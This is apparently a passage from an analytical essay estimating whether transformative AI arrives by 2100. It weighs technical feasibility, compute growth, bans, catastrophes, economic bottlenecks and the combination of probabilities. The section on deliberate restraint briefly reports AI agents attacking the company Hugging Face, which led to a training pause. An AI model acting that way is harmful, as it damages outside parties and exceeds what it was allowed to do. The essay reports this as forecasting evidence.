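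Recent results count against the strongest versions of this claim. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer wrote in 2023 that solving the ARC tasks, puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples, still seemed far off. In July 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* reported a score of 97.5% on the original set. On ARC-AGI-3, the newer test with unfamiliar games, the best score rose from under 1% at its release in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, which GPT-6 Astra achieved on the standard setup. Playing these games involves predicting what one's actions will do in an unfamiliar environment, which is close to what a world model is for.

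LeCun could reply that these environments are small and closed, unlike a kitchen or a building site. He could also point out that developers now train their leading models by trial and error as well as on text. He may therefore be right that training on text alone is not enough, but wrong about how much has to change.

For 2100, it matters most how long a missing idea would take to find. Suppose AGI needs one discovery, which has the same chance h of being made each year. With 74 years left after 2026, the chance that it is still missing at the end of 2100 is (1 − h)⁷⁴:

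| Chance of discovery per year | Average wait | Still missing at the end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 200 years | 69% |
| 1% | 100 years | 48% |
| 2% | 50 years | 22% |
| 5% | 20 years | 2% |

So even someone who expects the discovery to take a century on average should give it about a 52% chance of coming by 2100. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that an idea is missing, this obstacle alone contributes 0.50 × 48%, or 24 percentage points, to her probability of non-arrival. That is more than the 20% that LEAP's experts give to non-arrival for all reasons combined. To agree with them, she would have to think the idea is easier to find or less likely to be needed.

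The average wait is very hard to estimate. The rate Davidson used for famous mathematical conjectures, about 1 in 170 a year, would leave a 65% chance that the idea is still missing in 2100. But far more people and money now go into AI than into any conjecture, and AI systems increasingly help with the research, so a constant yearly chance probably overstates the wait.

### What the brain shows

The main argument for feasibility starts from the fact that human brains already have general intelligence, so the laws of nature don't forbid it. A brain is a physical system of limited size that runs on the energy from ordinary meals. If one physical system can do something, then in principle people could build another that does it too.

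The argument from the existence of brains rules out less than its defenders sometimes suppose. Landgrebe and Smith agree that intelligence comes from the brain and nervous system, but they deny that a computer can emulate these, and the existence of brains doesn't show that it can. The argument also doesn't refute Penrose, who thinks that brains use physics that present computers don't exploit. Even if the argument is sound, the first artificial general intelligence might have to be a machine made of living cells.

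The argument also leaves open how much computation it would take to find an intelligent system, which is a different question from how much it takes to run one. Cognitive scientists generally assume that human thinking must be tractable because, as *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* explains, a brain could not carry out a process that needed more particles than the universe contains. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that an intelligent program could be tractable to run but claim that finding it is intractable, so the brain's modest use of computation is not evidence against their claim.

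Guerzhoy extends the argument from running brains to producing them. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is intractable, then either an astronomically unlikely event happened here, or mathematicians are wrong to believe that some problems with easily checked answers have no fast solution. He thinks it is more reasonable to doubt that unproven belief than to accept that the unlikely event happened.

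But there is a selection effect, because we would find ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved however rare such planets were. Repeating evolution's search may also be too expensive for us. On Cotra's evolution anchor, it would take about 10⁴¹ operations with the algorithms of 2020, some 50,000 times what her model projects to be affordable in 2100. It would become affordable by then only if better algorithms cut the number of operations by nearly the maximum she allows.

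Finally, someone can fully accept the argument from the brain's existence and still expect AGI in 2150, because the argument doesn't show how long AGI will take to build. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first neurons to humans. Engineers work much faster, but how much faster depends on facts about AI research that we can't learn from brains.

### Copying a mind and changing the world

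Lucas's argument would not rule out transformative AI even if it were sound. He claimed only that the mind is "one respect better" than any given machine, because it can see that the machine's Gödel sentence is true. Work such as accounting or chemistry does not require this ability. Penrose's proposed physics would matter more if ordinary skills depended on it, but AI already performs many of those skills on conventional chips.

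Landgrebe and Smith argue that no AI can equal human intelligence, whether or not it copies the human mind. Even so, they expect narrow AI to "deepen and enhance the technosphere to an enormous extent". Since forecasters define transformative AI by its effects, a large collection of narrow systems could qualify. Landgrebe and Smith's chapters on language and social interaction give a stronger reason to doubt that transformative AI is possible. If machines could never master either, then management, teaching, care and negotiation would remain human work, which might hold back the rest of the economy.

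The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues concerns programs that behave like humans, but useful AI often doesn't behave that way. A program that learns chess by playing against itself is trained to win, not to make the moves a human would. The team also extends its conclusion to abilities such as reasoning, problem-solving and perception. If that extension held, machine learning could not supply most of what transformative AI needs. But the extension relies on the same step from arbitrary data to human behaviour that Guerzhoy rejects.

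The claim about missing ideas doesn't depend on a theorem. Missing ideas could keep transformative AI from arriving this century even though nothing makes it impossible, but only if existing methods, with ordinary improvements, can't transform the world first. LeCun's doubts are about human-level intelligence, but AI that never learned to handle an unfamiliar kitchen might still design drugs, write most software and run much of the research in other fields, which could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

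## Could it be feasible and still not arrive?

Even if transformative AI is possible and researchers find every idea they need, it could fail to arrive by 2100 because growth in computing power stalls, governments ban it, a catastrophe destroys the capacity to build it, or very capable AI leaves the economy much as it was. Any of these obstacles would have to last for decades, because a delay of ten or twenty years would still leave most of the century.

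*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) shows how much the extra time matters. Ari Allyn-Feuer works on AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders is an engineer at OpenAI. They listed ten steps towards AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour, and estimated the chance of completing each step by 2043 and by 2100. The table shows the chance of failure for seven of the steps, assuming in each case that the earlier steps succeed.

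| What goes wrong | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the AI costs more than $25 an hour | 84% | 25% |
| Production of chips and electricity can't grow enough | 54% | 1% |
| Regulation derails progress | 30% | 10% |
| AI itself causes a delay, for example by advising people to slow down | 10% | 5% |
| War derails progress | 30% | 10% |
| A pandemic derails progress | 10% | 5% |
| A depression derails progress | 5% | 2% |

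The extra decades almost eliminate the risk in the second row. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compare doubting that enough factories can be built by 2100 to arguing in 1880 that carmakers could never supply every household.

### Stalled inputs

AI has improved largely because developers use far more computing power each year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Spending can't keep growing at that rate for long.

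Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used only about 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, so they could grow faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share. If their computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples, they will use about 80% of it within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the industry does, so for their computing power to keep quadrupling, total investment in AI would have to more than double every year. Investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. If it doubled every year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $64 trillion in 2033, more than half of what the world produces today. Epoch AI concludes that investment can grow this fast only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy.

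Large projects also take longer to build. A new data centre takes one to two years, a very large power plant two to three, and a new factory for advanced chips four to five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Investors want to see what one round of spending earns before they pay for the next, so longer projects delay the rounds that follow. On this estimate, a company would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing power around 2035 instead of 2030. The delay could be shorter, since xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

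Two other sources of growth are running out. Training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, which has supplied roughly a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Epoch AI expects their length to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. Text is also limited. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a model trained with 4 × 10²⁷ operations in 2026 might need 400 trillion tokens, or word fragments, while Common Crawl, a public copy of the web, held about 240 trillion before 2023. Developers can reuse the same text several times in training. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that images, video and audio could roughly triple the available data.

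Electricity seems less of a problem in the long run. The International Energy Agency (2025), in *Energy and AI*, projected that data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than double their use in 2024 but just under 3% of the world's electricity. Local grids may be unable to supply a particular site for years, but the world can build far more power stations before 2100.

Ord wrote in February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". One reason was the limit on scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. He thought developers could increase the computation used for it about a hundredfold before it cost as much as the largest training runs they had already paid for. Reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can check the answer, as in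 mathematics and programming, so progress elsewhere may be slower than benchmarks suggest.

None of this has stopped growth yet. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, the main trends could feasibly continue until 2030, although a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, or shortages of chips or energy could end them sooner.

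The main reply to Ord is that AI can improve even if spending levels off. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* estimates that better algorithms multiply effective computation about threefold a year and better chips multiply it 1.4-fold. Together they multiply it about 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years, with no increase in AI's share of the economy.

A stall that lasts until 2100 would have to be far deeper than the slowdown Ord expects. Suppose transformative AI requires a million times more effective computation than the largest training run of 2026. At 4.2-fold a year, developers would get there in about ten years. With 74 years left, they would miss the end of 2100 only if average growth fell below:

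1,000,000^(1/74) − 1 = about 20% a year

If the requirement is a trillion times today's largest training run, growth must average about 45% a year to reach it by 2100. Both figures are far below recent growth, though sustaining even 20% a year for 74 years would be remarkable for any technology.

Growth could fall that low if chips reached physical limits and algorithms stopped improving at about the same time. Algorithmic progress depends partly on chips, because researchers need them to test new algorithms. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this dependence may be weak, and that AI which automates AI research has a good chance of accelerating progress even with a fixed stock of hardware. If that is right, a stall in chip production wouldn't be enough to prevent transformative AI.

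Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worry more about the cost of running AI than the cost of training it. They estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second and that computers are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient. Their 25% chance that AI remains too expensive in 2100 depends heavily on that estimate of the brain. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. Using his figure would eliminate the cost gap.

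A financial crash is probably the quickest way for the inputs to stall. During the Great Depression, American patent applications fell by over 40% and did not pass their earlier peak until the 1960s. But inventors still produced a great deal in the 1930s, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out. Even a three-decade delay would move transformative AI only from 2050 to 2080. A crash could delay it until 2100 if investors kept returning to AI and losing money for generations. That looks unlikely while AI companies' revenue is growing so fast. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

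### Deliberate restraint

AI companies paused some of their own training several times in 2026. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked the software company Hugging Face. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that in September OpenAI paused training of its latest models until it had better safeguards. By mid-November, Epoch AI had tested GPT-6.2, a newer version of Astra, on its own staff's work.

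Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the AI industry to slow down. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordination between companies and cooperation between countries. He wants transformative AI to be developed more carefully, which is compatible with its arrival well before 2100.

Transformative AI could arrive even under much stronger measures. Rodriguez and Cox describe a plan, discussed on the 80,000 Hours Podcast in July 2026, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down. Under it, only 8% of Americans would still be in paid work by the mid-2030s. AI with that effect would be transformative by almost any definition.

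Governments are quite likely to restrict individual systems. In a LEAP survey from May and June 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models already on the market. Such measures keep some or all customers from using a system, but developers can still build more advanced ones.

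To prevent transformative AI, a ban would have to be adopted and then last. Scott Alexander gives one of the few published estimates for adoption in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He puts the chance that the United States and China would agree on a well-designed pause at 15%, if the United States decided today that it wanted one and opened talks. He thinks a deal is possible because Chinese leaders have expressed concern about AI and a pause would gain time for China, which is behind. But he notes that China has a reputation as a difficult negotiating partner and that the Trump administration might mishandle the talks.

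The second part is a matter of compounding. Suppose a worldwide ban starts in 2035 and has a constant chance of failing each year. It must then last 66 years:

| Chance of failure per year | Still in force at the end of 2100 |
|---|---|
| 0.34% | 80% |
| 1% | 52% |
| 2% | 26% |
| 5% | 3% |

If a forecaster thinks such a ban has a 20% chance of happening and a 1% chance of failing in any year, it has a 52% chance of lasting until 2100. It therefore adds 0.20 × 52%, or about 10 percentage points, to the probability of non-arrival. With a 2% yearly chance of failure, it adds about 5. The true figures are slightly higher, because a ban that fails in the 2090s might leave too little time to build transformative AI. The 10% that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give to regulation therefore requires a ban that is either fairly likely or very durable.

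A ban's yearly chance of failure may rise as computing gets cheaper. If chips improve 1.4-fold a year, a training run that costs $10 billion at the start of the ban would cost about $12 million twenty years later, even if nobody improves the algorithms. Inspectors would then have to watch thousands of small data centres instead of a few giant ones. A lasting ban would probably have to restrict chip production too. Ord suggests controlling the handful of companies that make the essential chipmaking equipment.

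He thinks a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is more achievable than most observers assume. If progress is gradual, the danger will become visible in existing systems, and leaders who believe their own families are at risk won't need a theoretical argument. He also expects verification to improve once people work on it seriously. During the Cold War, the superpowers sawed bombers in half and left the pieces where spy planes could see them, to prove the bombers had been destroyed. Countries could destroy matching numbers of AI chips and prove it in a similar way, or use chips that report their location.

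Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause because a moratorium continues until society decides to lift it, while a pause ends automatically. Over time, people might get used to a moratorium, and investors would stop betting that it will end. But he admits that chips could instead accumulate while several countries wait just below the permitted level, ready to race.

Ord's best historical example is human cloning. In the thirty years since scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, nobody has credibly reported cloning a person, although no inspectors watch the world's fertility clinics. Ord thinks most researchers don't want to do it. He adds that intellectuals around 1900 widely expected societies to breed genetically superior people as soon as they had the means, and would be astonished that later generations could do it and chose not to.

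But hardly anyone gains from cloning a person, and no country fears that a rival will gain a military advantage from it. Biological weapons are a closer comparison, since states had military reasons to want them. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then ran an enormous secret programme. AI may be easier to police than biological weapons as long as training requires data centres that use as much power as a city, but harder if that ever changes.

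A ban on superintelligence could also leave transformative AI legal. If governments allow everything up to the level of a skilled professional, millions of copies of permitted systems could replace most office work and speed up research. A limit on annual progress, another option Ord considers, would delay transformative AI without preventing it. Restraint could keep transformative AI from arriving by 2100 only if the limit on capability were low enough to rule it out, and if voters and governments kept giving up the benefits for decades.

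### Collapse

A catastrophe can prevent transformative AI by 2100 only if it comes first and civilisation then takes a very long time to recover. LEAP's experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. If AI progress is rapid, their median estimate is 15% for a catastrophe from any cause and 10% for one related to AI. These figures are little help in estimating the chance of non-arrival, because rapid progress here means AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, so transformative AI would exist before most of those catastrophes.

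The slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, is more relevant. For this case the Forecasting Research Institute gives a median of 2% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2100, and the median expert attributes roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. Dividing 2% by 0.30 gives a total of about 7%. (This is only approximate, since it combines two medians.)

Estimates for engineered pandemics are similar. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite a 2008 survey of experts on catastrophic risk that gave a 10% chance of such a pandemic killing more than a billion people by 2100. They also cite Ord's *The Precipice*, which gives a 3% chance that, within a century, one kills everyone or permanently destroys humanity's potential.

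Even so, most catastrophes on this scale would leave billions of people alive, along with their libraries and many of their factories. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, and governments built some of the first electronic computers during it. A war over Taiwan would be especially bad for AI, because factories there make most of the world's AI chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance that war derails AI by 2043 at 30%, partly because of this risk. But a replacement factory takes four or five years to build, so even a slow recovery of the industry would probably take one or two decades.

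How much a catastrophe matters depends on when AI would otherwise have arrived. Suppose the 7% is spread evenly over the 74 years from 2027 to 2100:

- If AI would otherwise arrive at the end of 2050, the chance that a catastrophe comes first is 24/74 × 7%, or 2.3%. It must then delay AI by more than 50 years. If one catastrophe in ten does that, collapse prevents arrival by 2100 with a probability of about 0.2%.
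- If AI would otherwise arrive at the end of 2090, the chance that a catastrophe comes first is 64/74 × 7%, or 6.1%. A delay of just over ten years is enough. If half of all catastrophes cause one, the probability is about 3%.

The shares of one in ten and one in two are guesses, but the difference between the cases doesn't depend much on them. Collapse matters mainly in futures where AI would have arrived late anyway.

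Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agree that most disasters would only delay AI. They write that a war, pandemic or depression could halt development for decades and still leave time before 2100, unless people durably lost the ability or desire to build AI. Their 10% for war by 2100 is hard to reconcile with this. It is higher than the 7% that LEAP's answers imply for all catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity combined, and most of those would not stop AI for good. They do assume a world where AGI is close, and they expect war to be much more likely in that world because a country losing the race might attack before it lost everything. The victors of such a war could also ban AI, but then the ban would be the reason AI didn't arrive.

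A catastrophe on its own would have to do more lasting damage than any in modern history to prevent transformative AI. Human extinction would be enough, as would a nuclear winter that killed most people and left the survivors farming by hand for generations. Advanced chips are more vulnerable than most technologies because they depend on thousands of specialised suppliers. But the survivors would know that AI was possible and roughly how to build it, which nobody knew when AI research began in 1956.

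### Capable AI in a slow economy

AI could also become very capable without transforming the world, because the work it can't do holds back the rest. Suppose making a product takes 100 hours of labour. AI learns to do 80 of those hours of work and does it 100 times faster, while the other 20 still require people. The total falls to:

80/100 + 20 = 20.8 hours

The economy can then produce about 4.8 times as much with the same labour, although AI is 100 times faster at most of the work. Even if AI did its part instantly, output would rise only fivefold (100/20). Both figures assume that displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks. If they can't, and each product still needs the same amount of that work, output may not rise at all, because the same people must still supply the remaining 20 hours.

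A fivefold increase is still large. Spread over 50 years, it adds about 3.3 percentage points to annual growth, which would more than double the growth rate of an economy growing at 3%. If AI can do only half of the work, output at most doubles, which adds at most 1.4 points to annual growth over the same period. So whether a bottleneck prevents transformation depends on how much of the economy's work AI can't do.

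In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI's effects will be slow. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products and getting people to adopt those products. Invention can be fast while the other two steps remain slow, because organisations have to change how they work, and regulators and customers want proof of safety where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades.

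History gives reason to expect a delay between a new technology and its large economic gains. When factory owners first got electricity, they used it to replace steam engines and kept the old layout. The large gains came only after they redesigned their factories, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note. They add that British income per person never grew by more than 1% a year in the 1700s, even as steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that powered them.

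The same history counts against non-arrival by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor call electricity a normal technology too, and it transformed daily life within a few decades. If AGI exists by 2045 and takes 40 years to spread, the transformation comes by 2085. Slow adoption would prevent arrival by 2100 only if AGI also came late or took much longer to spread than electricity did.

Alexander expects a shorter delay. He gives a 50% chance that less than ten years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. The personal computer took about 20 years to spread through most workplaces, and AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer companies' revenue did at the same stage. AI could also install itself and train its users, which a new computer could not. He thinks regulation is the main thing that could make the delay longer than ten years.

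Ord adds a further delay for experience. He compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate, who would be the best applicant for any entry-level job but could not yet run Apple. Some skills take time to acquire because they require learning from events that haven't happened yet, such as the next business cycle. He estimates this delay at six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

Other economists' models suggest that full automation could greatly speed up economic growth. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, start from the standard idea that doubling the number of workers and machines roughly doubles output. A larger workforce also includes more researchers, who improve technology, so output can more than double. In a modern economy, people don't have more children when output rises, so higher output doesn't lead to more workers. But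 companies could use their profits to build more AI workers, which would raise output and pay for still more. Erdil and Besiroglu think growth could plausibly become about ten times faster if AI can replace most human labour, but that high confidence in this is unwarranted. Davidson reached a similar conclusion in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report on whether the world economy could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100.

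These models and the bottleneck argument conflict less than they appear to. In the example above, if AI does 95% of the work, the limit on output rises from five times to 20 times. At 99% it is 100 times, and at 100% human labour no longer limits output. Erdil, Besiroglu and Davidson mainly describe what happens near the end of that sequence, while Narayanan and Kapoor describe the long period before it. They disagree about how soon, if ever, the last few percent will be automated.

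For a bottleneck to last until 2100, a large part of the economy would have to stay out of AI's reach for 74 years. Laws could reserve some work for people, such as judging court cases, and customers might insist on human nurses or teachers. Clinical trials and building projects take time however well they are planned. Many other bottlenecks would attract enormous investment, because whoever removed one would collect much of the value it had been holding back.

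LEAP's 20% does not include scenarios where AGI arrives but changes little, so a forecaster who uses it as her probability that transformative AI does not arrive should raise it to account for slow adoption.

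## How are obstacles, steps and differing forecasts combined into one number?

A forecaster who has given each obstacle a probability still has to combine them into a single probability of non-arrival. Suppose, for illustration, that she sees a 6% chance that AGI is too hard for this century, a 4% chance of a lasting ban, a 3% chance that civilisation collapses and a 4% chance that computing power stalls for good. Any one of these would prevent arrival. The probabilities add up to 17%, but that sum counts futures with both a ban and a collapse twice.

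If the obstacles are independent, so that the occurrence of one doesn't change the chance of another, she can multiply the chances of avoiding each:

0.94 × 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.96 = 84.0%

That leaves a 16.0% chance that at least one obstacle occurs.

The total must lie between 6% and 17%, however the obstacles are related. It is 17% if no two of them can happen together, and 6% if the three smaller ones happen only in futures where AGI is too hard anyway. If the obstacles are independent, the total is about 16%, so a connection between them can lower it by up to about 10 points but raise it by only one.

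Connections are likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AGI is much harder than it looks. Research then drags on, investors lose patience, and a ban or a war has more decades in which to happen. Say that each obstacle is seven times as likely in this hard world as it is on average, and a third as likely as average in the other 90% of cases. The overall chances are still 6%, 4%, 3% and 4%. But the chance of at least one obstacle is 76.2% in the hard world and 5.5% otherwise, so the total is:

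0.10 × 76.2% + 0.90 × 5.5% = 12.6%

The total is lower than 16.0% because the obstacles now tend to occur in the same futures. A few pairs, however, are less likely to occur together. For example, a worldwide ban requires governments that cooperate, and such governments are less likely to fight a ruinous war.

Multiplying probabilities without checking whether the events are connected is a well-known mistake. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* gives the example of a paediatrician who estimated the chance of two cot deaths in one family by multiplying, as if the deaths were independent. Siblings share genes and a home, so a first death can make a second more likely. Our forecaster can avoid the mistake by estimating the chance of each obstacle on the condition that the earlier ones don't occur. She asks how likely a ban is if AGI is not too hard, then how likely collapse is if AGI is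 not too hard and there is no ban, and so on. The multiplication is then exact, even if the obstacles are not independent.

A long list of obstacles can also inflate the total, as *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes. If a forecaster lists 20 independent obstacles and gives each a 4% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 56%. If the right figure for each is 1%, the total is 18%. Few people can tell a 1% risk from a 4% risk by intuition, so she should group similar obstacles and check whether she finds the total believable.

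### Which comes first

Collapse prevents arrival only if it comes first, so its 3% depends on when AI would otherwise arrive. A hazard is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard h is the same every year, the chance of the event within T years is 1 − (1 − h)^T. For a disaster that would end AI development for the rest of the century, with a hazard of 0.1% a year, this gives:

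- over the 74 years from 2027 to 2100: 1 − 0.999⁷⁴ = 7.1%
- over the 24 years from 2027 to 2050: 1 − 0.999²⁴ = 2.4%

If transformative AI would otherwise arrive at the end of 2050, the disaster therefore has a 2.4% chance of preventing it, and the risk after 2050 is irrelevant.

A forecaster who is unsure of the date can average over her possible dates. Suppose that, without a disaster, she gives a 50% chance of arrival at the end of 2050, 30% at the end of 2075, and 20% to no arrival by 2100. The disaster has a 4.8% chance of happening within the 49 years to 2075, so it adds:

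0.50 × 2.4% + 0.30 × 4.8% = 2.6 percentage points

It adds nothing in the other 20% of futures, where AI doesn't arrive in time anyway. Her probability of non-arrival is 22.6%. Adding 7.1% to 20% would have given 27.1%.

Now suppose AI progresses faster than she expected, so she changes her two arrival dates to 2035 and 2050. The disaster then adds only 1.2 points. Her probability of non-arrival falls to 21.2%, although she hasn't changed her mind about the disaster or the 20%.

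Arrival and disaster are competing hazards, because whichever happens first rules out the other. If AI has a 3% chance of arriving each year and the disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening, the disaster comes first about one time in 31. If AI's yearly chance is only 0.5%, the disaster comes first one time in six.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates for war depend heavily on the length of exposure. In 2021, six superforecasters gave a median 14% chance that within five years China and Taiwan would fight a conflict with at least 100 deaths. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume a constant hazard and get 26% for ten years and 36% for fifteen. They expect transformative AI, if it comes by 2043, to come near the end of that period, which leaves many years in which a war could stop it. They advise anyone who expects transformative AI within five or ten years to substantially reduce the estimates for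 war, pandemics and other disruptions.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

Forecasters can also multiply probabilities to estimate the chance that a series of steps will all succeed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did this for their ten steps towards "transformative AGI", which they define as cheap AI that can do nearly all valuable work. They were writing for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges' estimates of the chance of such AI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%.

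The table gives their chance of success at each step if the earlier ones succeed, with the product of all the steps so far.

| Step | By 2043 | Product so far | By 2100 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% | 85% | 85% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% | not an issue | 85% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% | 75% | 64% |
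| Robots become cheap and good | 60% | 2.3% | 90% | 57% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 1.1% | 99% | 57% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.7% | 90% | 51% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% | 95% | 49% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.5% | 90% | 44% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% | 95% | 42% |
| Depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% | 98% | 41% |

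Some of these figures are themselves products of other probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 and a 75% chance that such a war would delay AGI past that year. Multiplying the two gives a 30% chance of derailment by war.

The low result for 2043 comes mostly from the five technical steps, which have only a 1.1% chance of all succeeding, even with every political and economic risk set aside. Doubling each technical estimate, capped at 100%, and removing the risks of regulation and AI-caused delay raises the result to only 14%.

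The estimates imply a 59% chance that transformative AI does not arrive by 2100, with about 43 percentage points from technical failure and 16 from the other risks. The 59% is almost three times the 20% that LEAP's experts give, partly because LEAP uses an easier target that doesn't require AI to do physical work. Removing the step for robots raises the estimated chance of arrival by 2100 from 41% to 45%.

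The list for 2100 leaves out learning speed because AGI invented in 2060 or 2070 would have decades to learn even subjects that take a long time to learn. If it were invented in 2038, it would have only a few years to learn skills that take people much longer.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky argues that this method can make almost anything look unlikely, and calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast as an example. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and so at most a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets implied 75%.

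Trump's early success was evidence that Silver had misjudged the race, so the estimate of Trump's chances in the later stages should have risen. People find this adjustment hard to make in advance because imagining a surprising success changes their minds less than seeing one. They can therefore set the later probabilities too low even when they know these must be conditional on earlier success.

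A simple model shows how large the adjustment can be. Suppose AGI requires five steps. In half of all possible futures AI research goes well and each step has a 90% chance of success. In the other half it goes badly and each has a 30% chance. Averaged over both, each step has a 60% chance, and multiplying five of these gives 7.8%. The correct answer is much higher:

0.5 × 0.90⁵ + 0.5 × 0.30⁵ = 29.6%

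Each success makes it more likely that research is going well, so the correct conditional chances are 60%, 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%. A forecaster who used 60% for all five steps would underestimate the chance that they all succeed by a factor of almost four. Ignoring connections between steps or between obstacles usually makes non-arrival look too likely, because these connections raise the chance that all the steps succeed and lower the chance that any obstacle occurs.

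The technical steps towards AGI are probably connected. Better algorithms would make AGI cheaper to run, reduce the number of chips it needs, and make robots easier to control. Cheap and capable AI would also attract money to build more chip factories.

People also avoid probabilities close to 100%, partly because they have learned to beware of overconfidence. Ten steps at 90% each have a 35% chance of all succeeding, while ten steps at 99% each have a 90% chance. So a forecaster who writes 90% for each step because 99% sounds arrogant will make a likely event look unlikely. A sceptic can lower the result further by adding steps.

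Some of the steps may also be unnecessary. Trump won enough delegates to avoid the contested convention that Silver had listed as the sixth stage. AI could likewise transform the economy without good robots if it directed human workers, although this wouldn't count as "transformative AGI". The list includes five kinds of event that could derail AI but none that could speed it up, such as a crash programme by a government that fears losing an arms race. The estimates for the technical steps imply a 99% chance that AI is off course for 2043. If an event that speeds AI up has a 3% chance of putting it back on course in time, the total rises from 0.4% to about 3.4%.

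Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss Silver's mistake and deny repeating it. They say their estimates are already conditional, and that several would otherwise be very different. The 46% for chips and power would be much lower if it didn't assume a world that is close to AGI and builds factories and power stations far faster than today. They also expect war and regulation to be more likely in such a world, which lowers the result. They argue that their steps are general enough to cover many routes to AGI, and cite the 41% for 2100 as evidence that their method doesn't always produce tiny numbers.

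That check shows that the time limit matters a lot, but it doesn't show that the 2043 estimates adequately account for the earlier steps having succeeded. For 2100, a smaller correction to each step would have a large effect. Moving every estimate in the 2100 column halfway to 100% would raise the chance of arrival from 41% to about 65%.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the blogger jefftk (2016) defends the method more generally. Yudkowsky had criticized his estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. jefftk replies that his figures were conditional too. For example, he had thought it unlikely that simulating a revived person would cost too much, because any society that got that far would probably have very cheap computers. But he admits that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave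 a 75% chance of failure.

He also points out that Yudkowsky's case rests on only two examples, Silver's forecast and his own, and nobody yet knows whether his own was wrong. Businesses routinely use the same method to estimate how many website visitors will become customers, and it works fairly well. But businesses can measure how many people pass each stage, whereas nobody has data on how often civilisations invent AGI algorithms and then fail to make them cheap.

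Splitting a forecast into steps works best when the steps are necessary and have little to do with each other. Davidson gives the example of finding a unified theory of physics, putting a person on Mars and constructing a building over a kilometre tall, all by 2036. Success at one would barely change the chance of success at the others, so it makes sense to estimate each probability separately and multiply them. AGI is a less clear case, because one learning method might produce vision, planning and social skills together.

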